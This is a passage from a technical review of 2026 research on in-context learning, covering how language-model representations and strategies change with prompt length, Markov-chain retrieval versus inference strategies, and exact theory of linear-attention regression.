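Only the weekday experiment examined both representations and predictions. The label and arithmetic experiments measured only answers, so they can't show whether a mapping has disappeared or the model has just stopped using it.

The closest result to context replacing pretrained meaning is the earlier ring of fruits and vegetables, where apple and orange moved apart in late layers. But that map showed only two directions, and the pretrained association could have survived in others, just as the new weekday ring would not have appeared on a map of the first two components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that one model represented two graphs at once, but both came from the prompt, so neither had the advantage of pretraining.

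Some of these tasks require the model to keep using the old meaning. To label a glowing review "negative" on purpose, a model must still recognize that the review is glowing. The simplest way to get 138 for "123 + 10" is to compute 133 and add 5. In both cases, the prompt only needs to change the last step, which turns the ordinary result into the answer. The shuffled weekdays are different because a model can learn the new ring without knowing the calendar. The calendar ring remained anyway.

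## Classification, sequence continuation and number series: whether representations change gradually

The grid and weekday experiments all gave familiar words a new arrangement. In 2026, four research groups tracked representations as prompts grew in a wider range of tasks and mostly found gradual change. The clearest exception is a turning point in how a model attends to long repeating series of numbers. But some measurements were widely spaced, so a curve that looks smooth could hide a jump.

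### Labels taken from the model's own activations

When a prompt labels reviews as positive or negative, a model can score well by recognizing the sentiment, without learning from the examples. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by deriving the labels from the model's activations. The researchers took sentences about everyday moral conduct, averaged each sentence's activations at a chosen layer into one vector *h*, and projected it onto a direction *w*. Sentences with a positive *w·h* got the label 1, and the rest got 0. A prompt then listed 500 labeled sentences, and the researchers checked whether the model favored 0 or 1 just before each label appeared.

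The experiment covered eight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. One choice of *w*, the moral direction, separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The others were principal components of the sentence vectors, ranging from the first to the 512th, and the sentences barely differ along the 512th. Accuracy rose quickly for the moral direction and components 1, 2, 4 and 8. For components 32, 128 and 512, it rose more slowly and stayed much lower.

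At each position in the prompt, the final-layer sentence vectors form two clouds, one per label. Xiong and colleagues measured how easily a flat boundary can separate them, a quantity known as capacity. For a random direction *g*, let *v(g)* be the nearest direction that puts a whole cloud on the correct side of the boundary. Then

*1/capacity = average of ‖v(g) − g‖² over random directions g*

so a high capacity means that random directions need little correction. The researchers also measured each cloud's radius and dimension, and a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the distance between the two centers with the spread and overlap of the clouds.

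For the easy directions, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio rose with more examples, while radius and dimension fell. For the hard directions, capacity stayed low and the signal-to-noise ratio near zero. Xiong and colleagues describe the change as "progressive sharpening" and report no breakpoint.

This experiment takes a reading at every example, which is often enough to catch a jump. But each prompt contributes only one point to the cloud at each position, so the researchers had to combine 200 prompts to measure the cloud's geometry. Combining them could hide jumps that happen at different context lengths in different prompts.

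The geometry also correlates with accuracy, at 0.83 for capacity and −0.87 for dimension. These correlations pool easy and hard directions, and short and long prompts. An easy direction could have well-separated clouds and high accuracy at every prompt length, which would produce a strong correlation even if geometry and accuracy changed at different points within a prompt. The correlations therefore don't show whether the geometry changes before, with or after the behavior.

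### Why learning by averages has no threshold

Xiong and colleagues compared the models' answers with six simple learning rules. The best match was a prototype rule, which averages the vectors seen so far for each label and picks the label whose average is closer to the new sentence. The match is far from complete, since the axis on their plot is marked only from 50% to 70%. Some of the other rules would have classified the sentences more accurately from the same vectors, so the models did not use all the useful information in them.

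A prototype rule predicts gradual learning. Suppose the vectors for each label scatter around a center with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 60 directions, and the two centers are 2 apart. With perfectly known centers, the rule would be right 84% of the time. With centers estimated from examples, its accuracy is roughly as follows:

| Examples of each label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
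| 4 | 63% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 79% |
| 250 | 83% |

The gain per example is largest at the start and then shrinks, as it does when someone estimates the bias of a coin. There is no initial plateau because the examples don't have to outweigh an earlier belief that conflicts with the rule.

### Straighter paths through activation space

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* follows a different property in Gemma-2-27B. As the model reads, the vectors of successive tokens trace a path. If *v_k* is the step from token *k* to token *k* + 1, the bend in the path is the angle between one step and the next:

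*c_k = arccos(v_k · v_(k+1) / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_(k+1)‖))*

A straight line has an angle of 0°, while unrelated vectors of equal length give about 120°. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one. A straighter path should make the next point easier to extrapolate. Ordinary prose straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling its words greatly reduced the effect.

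In walks on a 36-word grid, short test walks became straighter as the preceding context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. But the researchers measured only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise together over five lengths will correlate strongly. Five points are also too few to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. For the version with a hidden grid, where each position has four words, they compared only two context sizes, so the shape of the curve is unknown.

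The few-shot tasks, which give eight worked examples before a test question, show the changes in more detail. In one task, each example named a country and then its capital. The researchers measured the question, the formatting between question and answer, and the answer separately, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The question's path became much less straight after the first example and then stayed about the same. The formatting's path straightened steadily with every example, and the answer's path did not change significantly. In a task that asked for the last of five items, the straightness of the formatting and answer paths first changed in one direction and then recovered.

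The drop after the first example is the closest these results come to a jump. Part of it could be due to position, because the first question is also the start of the prompt, where a model's activations are often unusual. A simple way to check this would be to put unrelated text before the first question.

On riddles, the model's representations were straighter across the list of answer choices with eight examples than with none, but less straight across the answer itself. Straightening therefore seems to track running text and repeated templates, but not whatever changes when a model works out an answer. A flat straightening curve for the answers isn't evidence that the model learns the task gradually.

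### A shared subspace for word meanings

In some tasks, the prompt mainly has to bring out knowledge that the model already has. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen2.5 models descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", and then a new description to name. Llama-3.1 70B named the right word 74.6% of the time with one example and 88.0% of the time with 24. More examples, up to 48, improved accuracy only slightly.

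The researchers searched for directions that distinguish concepts in the same way across layers 38 to 79, and found a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192. Within it, they calculated how dissimilar each pair of concepts was, then correlated these dissimilarities between prompts with different examples. The correlation rose steadily from 1 to 24 examples and then leveled off. The paper uses "sharp" for a change across depth, where the number of dimensions needed to hold 95% of the variance climbs abruptly from layer to layer around the middle of the network.

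Alignment could rise in this way without any reorganization. Two random sets of 24 examples resemble each other on average more than two single examples do. If *S* is the variance that comes from the concepts and *V* is the variance that one example adds by chance, the expected correlation after *N* examples is roughly

*alignment = S/(S + V/N)*

When *S* and *V* are equal, this gives 0.50 for one example, 0.80 for four, 0.96 for 24 and 0.98 for 48. The reported curve has much the same shape.

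The smallest prompt also contained one example, and with it the model was already right three-quarters of the time. Most of the change from continuing ordinary text to naming words may therefore have happened before the first measurement. The data support a gradual rise from 1 to 24 examples but can't rule out a jump between zero and one.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the subspace. They replaced the descriptions in the examples with mismatched ones, then restored only the subspace part of the activations from an intact prompt. Near layer 40, this recovered 91% of the log-probability the right word had lost. When they instead corrupted the description the model had to name, restoring the subspace recovered up to 98%. Removing the subspace from an intact prompt lowered the right word's log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts its probability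 by at least 63%. When they kept only the subspace, performance stayed nearly normal at most layers.

Random subspaces of equal size had much weaker effects than the selected one, but random directions are easy to outperform, as in Ransome's deletion of the grid map. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, however, random subspaces often did as well as the selected one.

Removing the subspace did less damage when there were more examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer, which fits this result better than their other interpretation, that it is part of a pattern of more robust reliance on the subspace. If the model relied on the subspace more, removing it should do more damage. A transfer test is stronger evidence for growing alignment. The researchers added the shift between two concepts in one prompt to the activations in another, which moved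 the model's prediction from one word toward the other. This worked better with more examples.

### Number series and the point where a pattern repeats

The clearest turn in the 2026 studies comes from series of numbers. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, gave Llama-3.2-3B comma-separated lists of three-digit numbers, each of which is one token. Most of the lists came from the logistic map, a formula that produces each value from the one before:

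*x_(t+1) = r x_t (1 − x_t)*

Depending on *r*, the values either repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers or are chaotic, never settling into a repeating cycle. The researchers also used constant series and a chaotic series from a simple weather model. They tested context lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens in steps of 100, with 20 series of each type.

At each layer, they treated the tokens as the nodes of a graph and weighted each link by the attention between its two tokens. One measure, the normalized Fiedler value, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalized Laplacian matrix. It is zero if the graph is split into separate parts and low if only weak links connect the parts.

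This connectivity stayed low at long contexts for chaotic series, while constant and periodic series had well-connected graphs. For series with periods of 32 and 64, connectivity first fell as it did for chaotic series, then began to rise at 300 and 400 tokens respectively and approached the curves for shorter periods.

Bao and colleagues infer that the model needs more context to resolve more complex patterns. Because of the spacing between measurements, the lowest points could lie up to 100 tokens to either side. We also can't tell from the measurements whether these points are kinks or rounded minima.

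The turn may appear late because the connectivity measure covers the entire prompt. A model can't detect the repetition in a series with period 64 until the first cycle ends, at 128 tokens. The attention graph for such a series had a tight cluster in roughly those first 128 tokens, like the clusters throughout the chaotic series, but nothing similar later. Attention may therefore change soon after the repetition begins. But the first cycle still makes up 32% of a 400-token prompt and 6% of a 2,000-token prompt, so an abrupt change in how the model treats new tokens could appear as a slow recovery. Measuring only the most recent tokens would distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one.

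The other measures changed gradually. One is similar to the Dirichlet energy in graph tracing, but uses attention weights as the links. It measures the share of the activations' squared length that lies in patterns varying sharply between strongly linked tokens. As the context grew, this share fell most for constant and short-period series and stayed relatively high for chaotic ones. The effective number of patterns grew for every type of series, and grew faster for the more complex ones. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the differences between types, so these differences depend on the order of the numbers and not just on how many different values appear. The broad trends also held in other Llama models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and SmolLM3.

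### What separates gradual tasks from abrupt ones

In the gradual cases, each example improves an estimate or brings out knowledge the model already has. In the tasks with a late, steep change, learning is delayed. Examples with flipped labels have to override a strong pretrained meaning, and a long-period series contains no repetition to learn from until its first cycle ends. Graph tracing has a milder delay, since a model can't copy a word's successor before that word has appeared.

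On this account, conversations that contradict what a model treats as true should also show a delay. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to factual questions. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two example questions with reversed answers. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed within the next few turns. In a replayed conversation about whether the model was conscious, answers to questions on that topic also switched sides, even along a direction chosen to withstand the opposite-day prompt, while answers about general facts mostly stayed on the same side. These reversals are large, but a few turns with different content can't show whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

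The comparison across tasks is rough because the studies used different models, measures and spacing between context lengths. Park and colleagues' breakpoints for small graphs were at about 13 and 26 examples, whereas the shortest contexts in the straightening and number-series experiments were 64 and 100 tokens. Some of the gradual curves could therefore begin after an early threshold.

A better test would change only the starting preference. Xiong and colleagues' prompts could keep the same moral sentences but replace the neutral labels 0 and 1 with the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable", swapped so that each word marks the opposite kind of sentence. The two clouds might be easy to separate in both versions, so the test should measure the activations from which the model predicts the label. If a strong starting preference causes the threshold, those activations should begin to change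 immediately with the neutral labels but only after a delay with the swapped words.

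## Mixtures of Markov chains: four competing strategies

Nobody can list everything a large language model has learned, so researchers have to estimate its starting preferences from its behavior. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem. Park and colleagues did this in the 2024 experiment cited in the opening section, where error dropped at around 64 training chains. They chose every rule their models saw in training, so they could test whether a model was recalling one of those rules or working out a new one from the prompt. Their models did both, and the balance depended on the amount of training, the number of rules and sometimes the context size.

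### The training task

The rule of a Markov chain is a table called the transition matrix. Each row gives the probabilities of the next symbol for one current symbol. Park and colleagues used ten symbols, so each of their chains has 100 probabilities. They drew each row at random, with every possible row equally likely.

They fixed a set of 4 to 2,048 chains. For each training sequence, they picked one chain from the set and generated 512 symbols from it, with nothing in the input to identify the chain. The models were two-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network used in most language models. The researchers then tested them on familiar chains from the training set and on new chains drawn in the same way, usually with 400 symbols of context. They measured error as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities and the true ones.

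### Four ways to predict the next symbol

A model can solve this task with a retrieval strategy, in which it looks for stored chains that fit the prompt, or with an inference strategy, in which it uses only counts from the prompt. Either strategy can work with single tokens or with pairs of neighboring tokens, which makes four combinations.

If the current symbol is *i*, retrieval predicts symbol *j* with a probability proportional to

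*Σ_n p_n L_n T_n(i→j)*

Here *T_n(i→j)* is the transition probability in stored chain *n*, *p_n* is how often that chain appeared in training, and *L_n* measures how well it fits the prompt. The fit is a product over the symbols *x_t* in the prompt:

*with single tokens: L_n = Π π_n(x_t)*

*with pairs: L_n = Π T_n(x_(t−1)→x_t)*

where *π_n(x)* is the long-run share of symbol *x* in chain *n*. Inference needs no stored chains:

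*with single tokens: P(j) = (count of j)/(length of the prompt)*

*with pairs: P(j) = (1 + count of i→j)/(k + count of steps from i)*

where *k* is the number of symbols. The added 1 keeps a step that hasn't occurred yet from getting a probability of zero.

For example, suppose a model has stored two chains with the symbols A and B, equally common in training. In the "sticky" chain, A is followed by A 80% of the time and B is followed by B 60% of the time, so two-thirds of its symbols are A in the long run. In the "alternating" chain, the symbol changes 90% of the time, and half of its symbols are A. The prompt is A B A B A.

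With three As and two Bs, single tokens hardly distinguish the chains. The fit is (2/3)³ × (1/3)² = 0.033 for the sticky chain and (1/2)⁵ = 0.031 for the alternating one. Pairs separate them clearly, with a fit of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0064 against 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The four strategies then give these probabilities that the next symbol is B:

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
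| Single-token retrieval | 0.51 × 20% + 0.49 × 90% | 54% |
| Pair retrieval | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 90% | 89% |
| Single-token inference | 2 of the 5 symbols are B | 40% |
| Pair inference | (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) | 75% |

If the prompt alternates without exception, pair retrieval levels off at 90%, because no stored chain alternates perfectly. Pair inference reaches 90% after eight steps from A to B and then approaches 100%. The better strategy therefore changes with context size, although each strategy's predictions change gradually.

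Park and colleagues ran a similar test by giving a model the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2. When the model mostly used pair inference, it continued the pattern correctly. After more training, when it mostly used pair retrieval, it followed the stored chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one-third.

### Telling the strategies apart

Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt to test whether a model uses pairs. Shuffling preserves the single-token counts but destroys the pairs, so it raises error only for models that depend on pairs. To detect retrieval, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain, worked out the transition matrix implied by its predictions, and compared that matrix with the training chains and with an equally large set of fresh random chains. If the model uses retrieval, the matrix is closer to the training chains.

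They also estimated how much each strategy contributes. They looked for weights *w_a*, none negative and all adding up to 1, that minimize the average of

*(p_model − Σ w_a p_a)²*

where *p_a* is the prediction of strategy *a*. The fits were very close, with errors of around 0.001. As a check, the researchers added four arbitrary predictors, including one that always predicts the symbol 0, and the fit gave them almost no weight.

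Some stored chains could also be found inside the models. The researchers converted the output of individual neurons into next-symbol probabilities and picked the best match for each row of a chain. In a model trained on 4 chains, the average divergence was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for unseen ones. With 2,048 training chains, the figures were 0.17 and 0.18, so there was little sign that single neurons had memorized particular chains.

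### Transitions over training and over the number of chains

Early in training, the models predict from single-token counts in the prompt. With few training chains, they then switch to single-token retrieval and later to pair retrieval. With more than about 64 chains, the error drops suddenly at around 600 training steps as pair inference appears. With a moderate number of chains, pair retrieval then slowly replaces pair inference. Pair retrieval predicts the training chains better, which is all that training rewards, but it predicts new chains worse. With 2,048 chains, pair retrieval didn't noticeably replace pair inference within the roughly 108,000 steps of training.

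Where these boundaries fall depends on the experiment's design. A model with vectors four times as wide needed about 1,024 chains before pair inference appeared. With only two symbols instead of ten, the chains were so easy to memorize that pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) reports a threshold in model size above which transformers estimate transitions from the prompt instead of memorizing. Park and colleagues saw a similar threshold when they trained every model for the same number of steps. It disappeared when they gave every model the same amount of computation, which let the smaller ones train for longer. A threshold in model size can therefore arise because larger models learn faster per step.

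None of these transitions shows that a finished model would change its strategy partway through a prompt.

### What changes along context size

Ideal versions of the four strategies need very different amounts of context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), calculated their losses on familiar chains with a training set of 128 chains. Pair retrieval nears its best performance at about 100 symbols and single-token retrieval at about 1,000. Pair inference matches pair retrieval only at about 10,000.

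A rough calculation explains these numbers. Retrieval works like the listener's choice between a coin and a pattern, but with 128 hypotheses instead of two. The true chain starts with log-odds of about −4.8. Each pair of consecutive symbols adds 0.9 on average to its log-odds against a randomly chosen alternative, so a few symbols are enough to rule out most alternatives, though the closest ones take longer. Single tokens provide only about a tenth as much evidence, because random chains have similar long-run shares of each symbol. Pair inference estimates ten rows of ten probabilities, and its average extra loss in a long context falls smoothly, with no threshold, to roughly 45/*N* after *N* symbols.

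The loss curves for single-token retrieval and pair inference also cross. Gibson and colleagues interpret the crossing as a change from identifying a chain in short sequences to estimating its statistics in long ones, but their figures imply the opposite order for these two strategies. At 1,000 symbols, single-token retrieval has nearly identified the chain, while pair inference still needs ten times as much context to match the best predictor. The curves are for ideal predictors, and a trained model doesn't have to use the best strategy at each length.

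In Park and colleagues' trained models, error on familiar chains always falls with more context. When they fixed the number of chains and the amount of training, the model's error generally matched that of a single dominant strategy as the context grew, so most of the improvement comes from that strategy having more context to use. On new chains, however, they found two cases in which the balance of strategies changes with context size.

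In one case, after long training on 16 or 32 chains, the error first rises and then falls as the context grows. The rise does not require a change of strategy. With a short prompt, pair retrieval averages over many stored chains, so its prediction is cautious. With a longer prompt, it mostly uses the chain that fits best, which is still the wrong one. For ten random symbols, predicting all of them equally gives an average error about 0.37 higher than predicting the true probabilities, while using a randomly chosen wrong chain gives one 0.90 higher. The closest stored chain does better than a random one, but Park and colleagues found that it was still worse than an average over all the stored chains. The later fall does involve a change of strategy, from pair retrieval to single-token inference.

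In the other case, the researchers shuffled the prompt but still scored the model against the original chain. With a short context, the model mostly used single-token retrieval, which shuffling doesn't affect, and its error fell. With a longer context, it relied more on pair inference and learned the meaningless pairs in the shuffled prompt, so its error stopped falling and rose slightly.

These results are direct evidence that fixed weights can produce different strategies at different context sizes, but weaker evidence that the change is sharp. Park and colleagues describe transitions over context size or training as sharp "at times", but they don't fit a transition point or width along context size. The clearest sudden changes they report are over training steps and the number of chains.

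### Why a model would prefer one strategy

Wurgaft and colleagues derive the choice of strategy from a trade-off between fit and complexity. One of their tasks simplifies the Markov chains to urns. Each sequence lists balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the model predicts the next ball. A memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls came from, while a generalizing predictor counts the balls drawn so far.

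Their formula gives the log-odds that a model will memorize rather than generalize:

*η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − C(D)*

Here *N* is the amount of training, *ΔL* is how much better memorizing fits the training data, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the size of the smallest resulting file. The penalty grows with *D* because the memorizing predictor must store every urn, while the program that counts balls stays the same size.

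This trade-off explains why a model can generalize for a while and then stop. Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates, and the model generalizes by counting. Later, memorization's better fit outweighs the penalty, and the model switches to memorizing. More urns delay this switch, and because each additional training step has less effect, the delay grows faster than the number of urns.

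The model's prediction is then

*σ(η) × memorizing prediction + (1 − σ(η)) × generalizing prediction*

With three fitted parameters, this formula closely matched real transformers on urns and two other tasks, including at combinations of training time and variety not used for fitting. For the urns, the average rank correlation with the transformers' predictions was 0.97. The weakest part is the complexity estimate, because a small file isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They also model only two strategies, though they expect that extending the formula to four would be straightforward.

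The formula doesn't predict a change of strategy within a prompt, because its weights depend on training and stay the same at every context size. The discount *N*^(1−α) also comes from how loss falls during training, so using the same curve for examples in a prompt, as Bigelow and colleagues later did, requires separate evidence that models learn from prompts at a similar rate. Wurgaft and colleagues leave transitions within the context to future work.

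### The circuits behind the strategies

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four strategies in two-layer transformers and looked for the parts of the network that produce each one. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

Pair inference relies on an induction circuit, which here averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Pair retrieval also begins by attending to the previous symbol, but then turns each pair into a vector *λ* and averages these vectors over the whole prompt:

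*φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(x_(i−1), x_i)*

The last part of the network combines this average, which the researchers call a task vector, with the current symbol to make a prediction. To test this account, they took the task vector from a prompt generated by one chain and inserted it into a prompt from another. The model's predictions then followed the chain the vector came from.

An average of this kind can't change suddenly, since at 100 symbols one more pair makes up only 1% of it. If a model that uses this circuit switches abruptly from one stored chain to another, the cause must be how later parts of the network respond to the gradually changing vector.

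The same paper explains why pair inference appears suddenly during training. The induction circuit needs both a first-layer preference for the previous position, δ, and a second-layer preference for matches, β. Each is almost useless without the other, so the main benefit is proportional to the product βδ. When both are near zero, the benefit is tiny and the loss stays on a plateau.

Two weak statistical effects slowly increase β and δ. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it has just left, which favors attention to the previous position. Once β and δ are large enough, each strengthens the other and the loss drops steeply. The researchers tested this by replacing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random one, which removes the effect that directly increases δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead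 of in proportion to it.

They also found two separate thresholds in the number of training chains. At around 94 chains, pair inference and memorization develop at about the same speed. When they trained 64 models that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed the induction circuit early, while others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Slowing that circuit's development roughly doubled the first threshold, and helping the model memorize by telling it which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. Above an estimated 7,000 chains, the model can't store the chains well enough for memorization to become its main strategy, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this second threshold because testing whether a model will eventually memorize can take arbitrarily long.

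### Whether a mixture of strategies is a switch

A weighted mixture of strategies has a context threshold only if its weights change quickly over a narrow range of context sizes. If the weights are the same for every prompt, as in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the model doesn't switch strategies.

Real models may adjust their weights to the prompt. When Park and colleagues fitted the weights on familiar chains and used them to predict the error on new chains, the models did slightly better than predicted. The researchers suggest that the pair-retrieval circuit may respond more strongly to familiar sequences. If so, the weights could shift as a longer prompt makes it clearer whether the chain is familiar.

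A close fit to a mixture also doesn't prove that the model blends strategies within each prompt. At 400 symbols on a familiar chain, the predictions of pair retrieval and pair inference are close, with a squared distance of roughly 0.016. A model that used pair retrieval alone on half its prompts and pair inference alone on the rest would look like an even mixture, with a fitting error of only about 0.004. Park and colleagues found errors of around 0.005 at the boundaries between strategies and interpreted them as a very slight departure from a mixture. Fitting the weights separately for each prompt would help show whether the model blends strategies or uses only one per prompt.

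A single circuit can also produce what looks like a blend. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which the next symbol depends on the last *k* symbols. They proved that a two-layer circuit can compare those *k* symbols with every earlier stretch of the prompt and give more weight to closer matches. A match at position *r* multiplies the weight by e^(β_r), where training sets β_r. Trained transformers showed the predicted attention patterns.

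Such a circuit could account for a result in larger models. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters sequences of digits from random chains, without saying what kind of sequences they were. The models predicted better than single-token inference but worse than pair inference. Suppose that a circuit looks only at the last digit and counts a match ten times as much as a non-match. About one position in ten matches by chance, so the matches receive about 53% of the total weight. This share stays roughly the same as the prompt grows, so the predictions remain a mixture of the two kinds of inference, with no threshold.

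If the circuit looks at the last three digits and multiplies the weight by ten for each match, its predictions can change abruptly after a single digit without any change of strategy. A full match has a weight of 1,000 but occurs only about once in 1,000 positions. After 100 digits without one, all the partial matches and non-matches together have a weight of about 590, so the first full match would immediately receive 63% of the total. An average over many prompts would hide this jump.

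## Linear regression: sharp transitions in models that can be solved exactly

Researchers had to train a model on the Markov-chain task to find out which strategy it would use, but for linear regression they can calculate the error of some simple trained models exactly. Their results include jumps, kinks and an infinite peak. But nearly all of these appear when the training changes, and the model theorists have studied most closely can't have a threshold in prompt length.

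In this task, each example pairs an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, with an output *y* = *w·x* + noise. The hidden rule *w*, known as the task vector, stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. If the rule is *y* = 3*x₁* − 2*x₂*, the prompt might contain two examples, (1, 0) with output 3 and (0, 1) with output −2, and the model would have to predict the output for (2, 1), which is 4. Without noise, *d* independent examples are enough to determine the *d* unknown numbers in *w*.

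### Stored rules and new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of task vectors that a transformer saw in training. According to Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like an ideal predictor that considers only the stored rules:

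*estimate of w = Σ w_j e^(−F_j/2ρ) / Σ e^(−F_j/2ρ)*

Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and *F_j* is the sum of the squared errors that stored rule *w_j* makes on the examples in the prompt. With enough training tasks, performance approached that of ridge regression, which works out the rule from the prompt alone:

*estimate of w = (Σ x_i x_iᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i*

When noise is low, a predictor with stored rules can identify a familiar one from a few examples, while ridge regression needs about *d* examples. Retrieval and inference differ in much the same way in the Markov chains.

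The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew ten-dimensional task vectors from a spherical cap, the set of all directions within a chosen angle of a central one. Transformers trained on a narrow cap did well on new tasks inside it and badly outside it. When the angle exceeded about 120°, transformers did about equally well in all directions, including those absent from training. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. The researchers varied the angle in steps of 15°, which is too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep rise.

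### When more examples first make things worse

A fixed predictor with stored tasks can get worse as its prompt grows, because the first examples lead it to retrieve the wrong task. Lin and Lee (2024) call this early ascent in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. Later examples correct the mistake.

A made-up case with one-dimensional inputs shows both stages. Suppose that the training tasks came in two equally common groups, one with slopes around +2 and the other with slopes around −2. The slopes in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise has a variance of 4, and every input has a size of 1. The true slope in the new prompt is 0, but its inputs resemble those of the first group, and each one adds 1 to the log-odds of that group. If the noise averages out, the best estimate of the slope after *N* examples is

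*2 · tanh(N/2) · 16/(16 + N)*

The tanh term is the first group's probability minus the second's. The last term is the weight the group's typical slope still has relative to the examples.

| Examples | Estimated slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 144 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The error rises within a few examples because the predictor chooses between two hypotheses, as in the coin-flip problem. It falls slowly because the predictor must then estimate a number. Small models trained on 16 or 32 Markov chains showed a similar rise and fall on new chains. Early ascent is therefore a real effect of context size and requires no change in the weights.

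### Three ratios and where the error peaks

Lu and colleagues wanted a theory of the change from stored tasks to new ones. They studied a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1. After some further simplifications, its prediction for a new input *x* is

*ŷ = xᵀ Γ h, with h = the average of (d·y_i x_i, y_i²) over the examples*

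Γ contains about *d*² trained weights. The prediction is linear in these weights, so training the layer is itself a regression problem with an exact solution. Lu and colleagues then let *d* grow without limit while keeping three ratios fixed:

*α = examples per prompt / d*

*κ = number of training tasks / d*

*τ = number of training prompts / d²*

The error on new tasks peaks at τ = 1, where there are as many training prompts as weights. If nothing in training penalizes large weights, the peak is infinitely high. For very long prompts and very many tasks, the error is

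*1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1*

With a noise variance of 0.01, this gives 0.52 at τ = 0.5, 1.01 at τ = 0.99 and 0.02 at τ = 2. Near the peak, the layer has just enough weights to fit every training answer, including the noise, but only if those weights take extreme values. Penalizing large weights lowers the peak.

The kink is at κ = 1. Lu and colleagues measured the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. For very long prompts and large training sets, it is

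*(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1*

where *c* is the ratio τ/α. The factor 1 − κ has a simple meaning. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the training rules span only a share κ of the possible directions, so training provides no information about the rest. With prompts of ordinary length, the gap declines smoothly instead.

Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with *d* = 100 match the results closely. Larger, nonlinear transformers showed similar behavior. Their error peaked when the number of training prompts was roughly proportional to *d*², with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13 across architectures. In one architecture, the gap between new and familiar tasks closed before κ reached 1. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to test tasks that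 differ in structure from the training tasks, and found that adding training tasks could then increase the error.

The curves for α look most relevant to context thresholds. For some values of κ and ρ, the error is lowest at a certain prompt length and then rises. Lu and colleagues used the same length for training and test prompts, so each point on a curve represents a different network. The rise therefore shows that training on longer prompts can produce a worse network, but not that a trained network gets worse when given a longer prompt.

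### The peak as a phase transition

*Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains the peak at τ = 1 with Landau theory, a standard tool from the physics of magnets. The theory describes a material by an order parameter, whose value minimizes an energy-like function. In the paper, the order parameter ξ is the effective penalty on large weights, including the part that comes from the limited training set. With no explicit penalty, ξ is closely related to the share of weight directions that training leaves undetermined. This share is 1 − τ below τ = 1 and zero above it, so ξ has a kink there.

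An explicit penalty λ acts like an external magnetic field and rounds off the kink. At τ = 1, ξ grows as the square root of λ, so a tiny penalty has a disproportionate effect. The sensitivity of ξ to λ becomes infinite at the critical point. The same factor appears in the prediction error, so a kink in the order parameter can produce an infinite peak in the error.

The peak disappeared when Kim and colleagues averaged over possible training sets before solving for the weights, so it comes from the large differences between the weights that different training sets produce. When prompts are long and κ is below 1, ξ already becomes very small once τ exceeds κ.

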